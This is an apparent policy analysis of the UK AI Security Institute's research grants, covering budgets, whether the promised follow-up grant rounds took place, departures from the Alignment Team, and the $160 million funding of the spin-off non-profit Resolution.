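The fourth link is advice to policymakers, which the institute's own staff have given. Irving worked on the wording of the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul, to get the technical details right. In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to The Straits Times, they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

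Some grant holders have advised policymakers directly, including the Turing Institute's researchers on disinformation and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on chatbots. There is no sign yet that AISI took up either group's proposals or that the government adopted them because of the grants.

Some of this research may be most useful to another part of government. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents go out of control. Its staff will need to find out why an agent did something harmful and make sure others learn from it. Carl Macrae's grant at Nottingham is for developing methods to do this, so the new unit has a clear reason to consult him.

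### The institute's budget

The institute's grants are large compared with its budget, though donors pay for part of them. DSIT (2025) published the official budget figures on 30 October 2025, and the chancellor, John Healey, announced an increase on 24 October 2026. The table compares these sums with the grant totals.

| Money | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's research and development budget | £66 million | 2025/26 |
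| Planned budget for the next four years | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Additional investment | £120 million | Announced October 2026; no period stated |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | At most £4 million awarded | Awards in 2025 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million promised; total awarded unknown | From March 2025 |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including donors' contributions | First awards in February 2026 |

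DSIT intended the £60 million a year to "maintain current operations", and warned that the figures were only a guide because it might move money between years. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, which will reduce what the money can buy. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

The three grant totals add up to £36 million if the whole Challenge Fund is spent. OpenAI and the Canadian government contributed about £6 million of that, so the institute paid at most about £30 million. That would be 16 per cent of its £186 million budget for the three financial years from 2025/26. The true share is probably lower, because other partners also gave money and some of the total may be computing credits.

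The published budget doesn't give staff numbers or separate grants from salaries. As a rough comparison, if a researcher at the institute costs £150,000 a year to employ, £30 million would pay for 200 years of work, or about 67 people for three years. Grants may buy more research time for the same money, because universities usually pay less. At £150,000 a year each, the five researchers on the German grant would cost £1.5 million over two years, well above the Alignment Project's maximum grant.

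The extra £120 million is half as much as the institute's whole four-year allocation. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for testing and research to understand what AI can do and what risks it poses, and for technical standards to reduce those risks. The Budget confirmed the sum a few days later.

The Treasury didn't say how many years the £120 million covers. If the institute spreads it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. If it has to spend the money in a single year, its budget will triple for that year and then fall back, which would suit buying computing power much better than creating permanent jobs. The Treasury did give a period for some smaller items, including £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects.

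A later Associated Press report suggests that the increase hadn't yet changed the usual budget figure. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV, put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British one. This implies about $80 million for AISI, or £60 million at the exchange rate CNA used in October.

The Treasury's description doesn't mention grants either. "Research" could include them, but in the same release the Treasury said £25 million of the £60 million for a new cyber defence programme would go to a challenge fund, and it announced no similar plan for AISI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the Budget by the technology trade association techUK, also lists the £120 million without a period or a share for outside researchers. If the institute spent a tenth of it on grants, that would be £12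 million, as much as new backers and money added to the Alignment Project in February 2026.

### Grants or staff?

The best reason to spend the money on staff is that they have access outside researchers lack. Outsiders usually have to wait until a company releases a model, and then can study only its answers. The institute's staff can test some models before release, and have had special access to companies' systems for training a model further. They also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies, whose information the institute couldn't simply pass to a university.

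Without this access, outside researchers can't warn a company about a dangerous weakness in a model before its public release. They also can't look inside a commercial model for signs of deception, or repeat its training to find the source of an unwanted behaviour. They can do both with an open model if they have enough computing power, but the results may not apply to the models people use most.

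Staff are also faster than grant holders. Even on the quicker of the two published timetables, a Challenge Fund applicant would wait at least eight weeks for a decision, and by then a company might have finished testing its model and released it. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports a debate in which Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, equated 12 months with three generations of frontier models. By that measure, a one-year project that tests the newest model at the start would end with results on a model three generations old.

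Good tests are becoming expensive too. In July 2026, the institute warned that cheap tests can make a model's hacking skills look weaker than they are, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails a task after an hour of computing may succeed if the tester pays for another day. Someone with a £200,000 grant could easily run out of money before reaching that point.

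The institute's staff also have more work to do. Burnham has offered their help to AI companies that want an independent evaluation of their models, and 10 Downing Street said he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries. Staff also have new international standards to write.

The institute's access to unreleased models isn't secure. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the Lords in June 2026 that developers gave the institute early access because they respected it. By September, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. The government replied, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. If the institute only tested unreleased models, it would have much less to do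 whenever a company refused access, but grant-funded work such as mathematical research on debate could continue unaffected.

Outside researchers are also freer to criticise. They don't need to stay on good terms with a developer to do their next test, and they can question the institute's own methods. Some developers help fund the Alignment Project, so the researchers aren't completely independent, but a professor with a permanent job has less to lose than an official whose work depends on access.

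Grants can also pay for expertise that the institute would struggle to hire. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are unlikely to leave Yale and MIT for the British civil service, but they can spend part of their time on a project. The institute also doesn't need a permanent specialist in phone networks or courts if it can fund one for a year.

Hiring became riskier in July 2026, when Burnham abolished DSIT on taking office. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The move brought the institute closer to power, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise their departments at random. A university team can keep working through such a change, as long as the new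 department keeps paying its monthly claims.

The case for funding staff rather than grants is much stronger for urgent tests of new models, and most of the extra £120 million should probably go to that work. Grants make more sense for theory, for fields such as medicine and law, and for experiments on models that anyone can use, because the institute's access gives its staff little advantage in those areas.

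The institute could also combine grants with its own testing. A grant holder could develop a test on public models, and institute staff could then run it on a company's unreleased model and share whatever results the company allowed. The grant holder wouldn't need access to the unreleased model, staff would get a new method, and the institute would have a clear example of a grant that improved its testing.

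### Outside scrutiny

There is no known audit, parliamentary report or independent evaluation of the grants. The Lords debate after DSIT's abolition was about whether the institute could keep up its momentum rather than what its grants had achieved. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, confirmed the institute's move and stressed that the AI minister would now attend cabinet.

Ministers have mentioned the institute's alignment research in Parliament only to express support for it. In the June exchange, the minister said alignment was something the government was "supporting in particular", but did not say how much of that support went to grants or what it had produced.

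Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to an independent assessment, but they object to the burden on staff, which doesn't show whether the funded research is good. To judge that, an evaluator would need to read the final reports that grant holders submit and ask staff which reports they had used.

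## Which promised later rounds took place

None of the promised later rounds is known to have opened. The government promised further phases of the systemic grants in 2024 and a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026. It announced the Challenge Fund as a single pot of money, which closed to applicants after five months.

| Programme | Stated plan | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Later phases worth the rest of the £8.5 million | One phase with 20 projects; no second phase known |
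| Challenge Fund | One fund of £5 million | Closed on 1 August 2025; no named successor |
| Alignment Project | A second round opening in summer 2026 | By August 2026, AISI thought a similar programme unlikely that year |

### The missing second phase of the systemic grants

The technology news site DIGIT reported in May 2024 that Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher at Cambridge, would lead the systemic programme and that the best proposals would grow into longer projects. When applications opened that October, AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* called the round "Phase 1". DSIT promised the rest of the money "in due course as further phases are launched". Conservative ministers had made the original promise, but the new Labour government repeated it three months after taking office, so the change of government doesn't explain why the later phases are missing.

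In August 2025, AISI still referred to the "Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme" in its answers to Alignment Project applicants. *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants*, from the commercial grants site Granted AI, described a second phase with "substantially larger awards", but the institute isn't known to have published an amount. On its grants page, AISI said that applications had closed and the 20 projects were under way, but it gave no date for another phase.

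This leaves at least £4.5 million of the original promise unaccounted for. The department may never have set the money aside, or it may have spent it on something else. The £5 million Challenge Fund was announced five months after the first phase opened, but no official is known to have linked it to this money.

The case for making the first grants so small depended on someone paying for follow-up work, so the lack of a second phase weakens it. The missing £4.5 million could have funded three long hospital studies at £1.5 million each. Without it, a team with a promising result has to persuade another funder to support work on a question the institute chose. Innovate UK and the research council EPSRC would be sensible places to try, since they ran the assessment and already know the projects.

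DSIT had planned to make the first awards in February 2025, so most of those projects should have ended during 2026. The institute should now have the final reports it would need to choose which projects to extend.

### The Challenge Fund closes early

The Challenge Fund seems to have closed earlier than the institute first intended. Contracts Finder gives the closing date as 1 August 2025, but *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a listing on a commercial tender site from about five months after the launch, showed the fund as open with seven months left. That would put the deadline around March 2026, the end of the government's financial year. The tender site may have had the wrong date, but the institute edited its official notices in October 2025 and could have changed the deadline then.

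An early closure may only mean the fund was popular. It attracted over a hundred applications in its first three months, so at the same pace it would have had about 170 by August. If a quarter of those were good enough and asked for £125,000 on average, funding them would have used up the whole £5 million.

The Alignment Project opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed, and it covered two of the fund's four priority areas, alignment and control. After the fund closed, researchers working on safeguards against misuse or on societal resilience had no obvious call to apply to. The institute has had no known open call for research in any area since the Alignment Project stopped taking applications on 10 September 2025.

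### From "this summer" to "unlikely"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) labelled the Alignment Project's 2025 timetable "Round 1", so it already had more than one round in mind. On 20 February 2026, the UK government announced that a second round was "due to open this summer". AISI's own announcement of the 60 awards was just as definite, and the project's website repeated the promise in March.

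By 13 August, AISI had changed the website to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run "further academic grant programs" and told readers to watch its grants page.

On 12 October, AISI's home page featured work on cyber security, persuasion and a partnership with Google DeepMind, but no grant call. The page still described the institute as part of DSIT, which the prime minister had abolished three months earlier, so the website can be well out of date.

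The August wording doesn't rule out a round in 2027, or a smaller programme before then. The word "academic" could mean that companies and non-profits, which were able to apply to the first round, might not be eligible for the next. AISI also wrote that the funders might consider projects above the £1 million limit in future. The first round took almost seven months from opening to announcement. If another opened in January 2027 and took as long, its awards would be announced in August, 18 months after the first.

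Neither the institute nor the government is known to have given a reason for the missing round. A lack of money is the obvious explanation, but it could account for the change only if the institute had been counting on funds that didn't arrive, because it already knew in February what 60 projects would cost and promised another round anyway. If AISI has awarded over £27 million, as it claims, the first round used up the fund, and a second would have needed new donors or a share of a budget that DSIT meant for existing work. The government announced its increase to that budget only in October.

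Between February and August, the institute also moved to the Cabinet Office, and several members of its Alignment Team left. The departures came before AISI changed its website, but that is not enough to show that they caused the missing round. Nobody involved is known to have connected the two, and AISI could have run a second round with outside reviewers, as it did for the systemic grants.

### Who left the Alignment Team

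Geoffrey Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* in May 2026 that he was leaving the institute. He said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called the role his favourite job so far and invited experienced research directors to take it over. He planned to start an alignment research non-profit and keep advising the institute.

The non-profit launched in June as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Two of its other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from the Alignment Team. The remaining four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. More of the institute's alignment researchers were to join them, but Resolution didn't say how many, so it isn't clear how much of the team is left.

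The institute still has an alignment team. In October it was advertising for someone to lead the team's work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations", according to AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute*. This sounds more like work on today's AI agents than on theorems about debate, though one job title is very little evidence.

Irving's advisory role could create a conflict of interest, because he now runs an organisation that may hire the institute's grant holders, fund them or apply for grants itself. He hasn't said what he will advise on. The institute could easily avoid the problem by keeping him out of grant decisions.

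### $160 million for one organisation

Resolution has already raised far more than the Alignment Project did. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation, the full $160 million is about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million. The base alone is three times the Alignment Project's total and about nine times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

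Resolution hasn't said how long the money has to last. It aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. If it averages 40 over three years and spends only the base funding, it will spend $900,000 (about £670,000) per person per year. The German team in the Alignment Project has at most £1 million for five researchers over two years, or up to £100,000 per person per year.

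Computing probably accounts for much of the difference. Resolution wants AI systems to do a large part of the research, from running experiments to informal mathematics, which takes a lot of computing power. It also plans to pay well above academic salaries. And it expects that AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that have weak security. Fixing weak security is expensive for a team of five, but costs much less per person for a team of 60.

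The research continues much of what the Alignment Team was doing, including debate, learning theory and the estimation of rare failures. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that Resolution would design small experiments to reproduce problems expected in superintelligent systems, and write mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can't use today's AI models to study how a debate with a hundred turns would go, for instance, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns.

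The biggest change is in how the founders want to organise the work. The Alignment Team used to divide a safety case into separate problems, so that a cryptographer and a psychologist could each solve one without meeting. Resolution wants its researchers in the same building as far as possible, because it expects their results to depend on each other. For example, learning theory might identify when in training a developer has the most influence over a model, but the developer might need debate to work out what behaviour to aim for. Separate groups that compare notes every six months would do so only six times if superintelligence arrives in three years.

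This is a good argument if time is as short as the founders think. It also casts doubt on whether 60 scattered grants will achieve much unless somebody is paid to combine the results. But everyone in a single organisation can make the same mistake. Resolution's research directors will have substantial freedom over what they study and whom they hire, but they all report to Irving, and one funder currently provides all the money. Irving had complained of groupthink in AI companies. His new colleagues recognise the danger and promise to support independent groups, but they have not yet done so.

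The grant also moved much faster. By Resolution's count, confirmation came six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. AISI's slower pace is partly excusable because it had to sort through more than 800 proposals, while Coefficient Giving was judging one from well-known people.

Resolution doesn't replace a second round of grants, because it mostly wants people to join its staff. A Yale economics professor could take £450,000 from the Alignment Project and stay at Yale. Resolution also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that it may make things worse for them by recruiting the experienced people who would otherwise have trained them.

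### After the grant runs out

The 60 current projects shouldn't lose their funding because of the missing round, since each has a signed agreement with its funder. They are less certain to keep getting expert advice. When ministers announced the awards, they promised "ongoing academic mentorship" from the institute's leading scientists, some of whom have since left. In August, AISI was still offering grant holders an expert researcher to discuss ideas with. It hasn't said publicly who took over the projects of any sponsors who left, or whether the remaining staff have time for 60 monthly calls.

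The difficulty comes when a grant ends, and the shortest projects may already be over. If a university hired a researcher for a year from March 2026, a start date AISI had said it would try to allow, the money would run out in February 2027. If a new call opened that January and took as long as the first, the researcher would go unpaid for about six months, and in practice would have found another job by Christmas 2026.

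A one-off grant round is a poor way to bring more theorists into alignment. Established professors like Bergemann and Morris will still be paid by Yale and MIT, and can keep thinking about AI without another grant. But younger people in their fields have to choose a subject that will get them a job, and a single grant programme with no known successor is a weak reason to choose alignment. Newcomers also tend to spend part of a first grant learning what the problems are, so a second grant to the same people would probably produce more than the first.

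Rejected applicants have also lost the chance to submit a revised proposal in a second round. Forty-one of them had written a full application with a sponsor's help, and some of those proposals are presumably as good as ones that won. Other funders could take on these proposals with little effort if AISI shared the list with the applicants' permission.

Researchers can look for money in a few other places. CIFAR may extend its Canadian projects for a second year. In September 2026, the British research agency ARIA, a partner in the Alignment Project, had funding open in two of its own programmes, Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, according to its *Funded projects*. Safeguarded AI already supports work on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, so it would suit some of the mathematicians much better than a psychologist who studies how people rate chatbot answers.

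Resolution also has a small budget for grants to others, to be split between outside alignment research and infrastructure for the whole field. It hasn't published the amount. If it were 5 per cent of the base, it would be about £4 million, enough for nine grants of the Alignment Project's average size if none went on infrastructure. Resolution also expects much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public, but a researcher whose contract ends in February can't plan around that yet.
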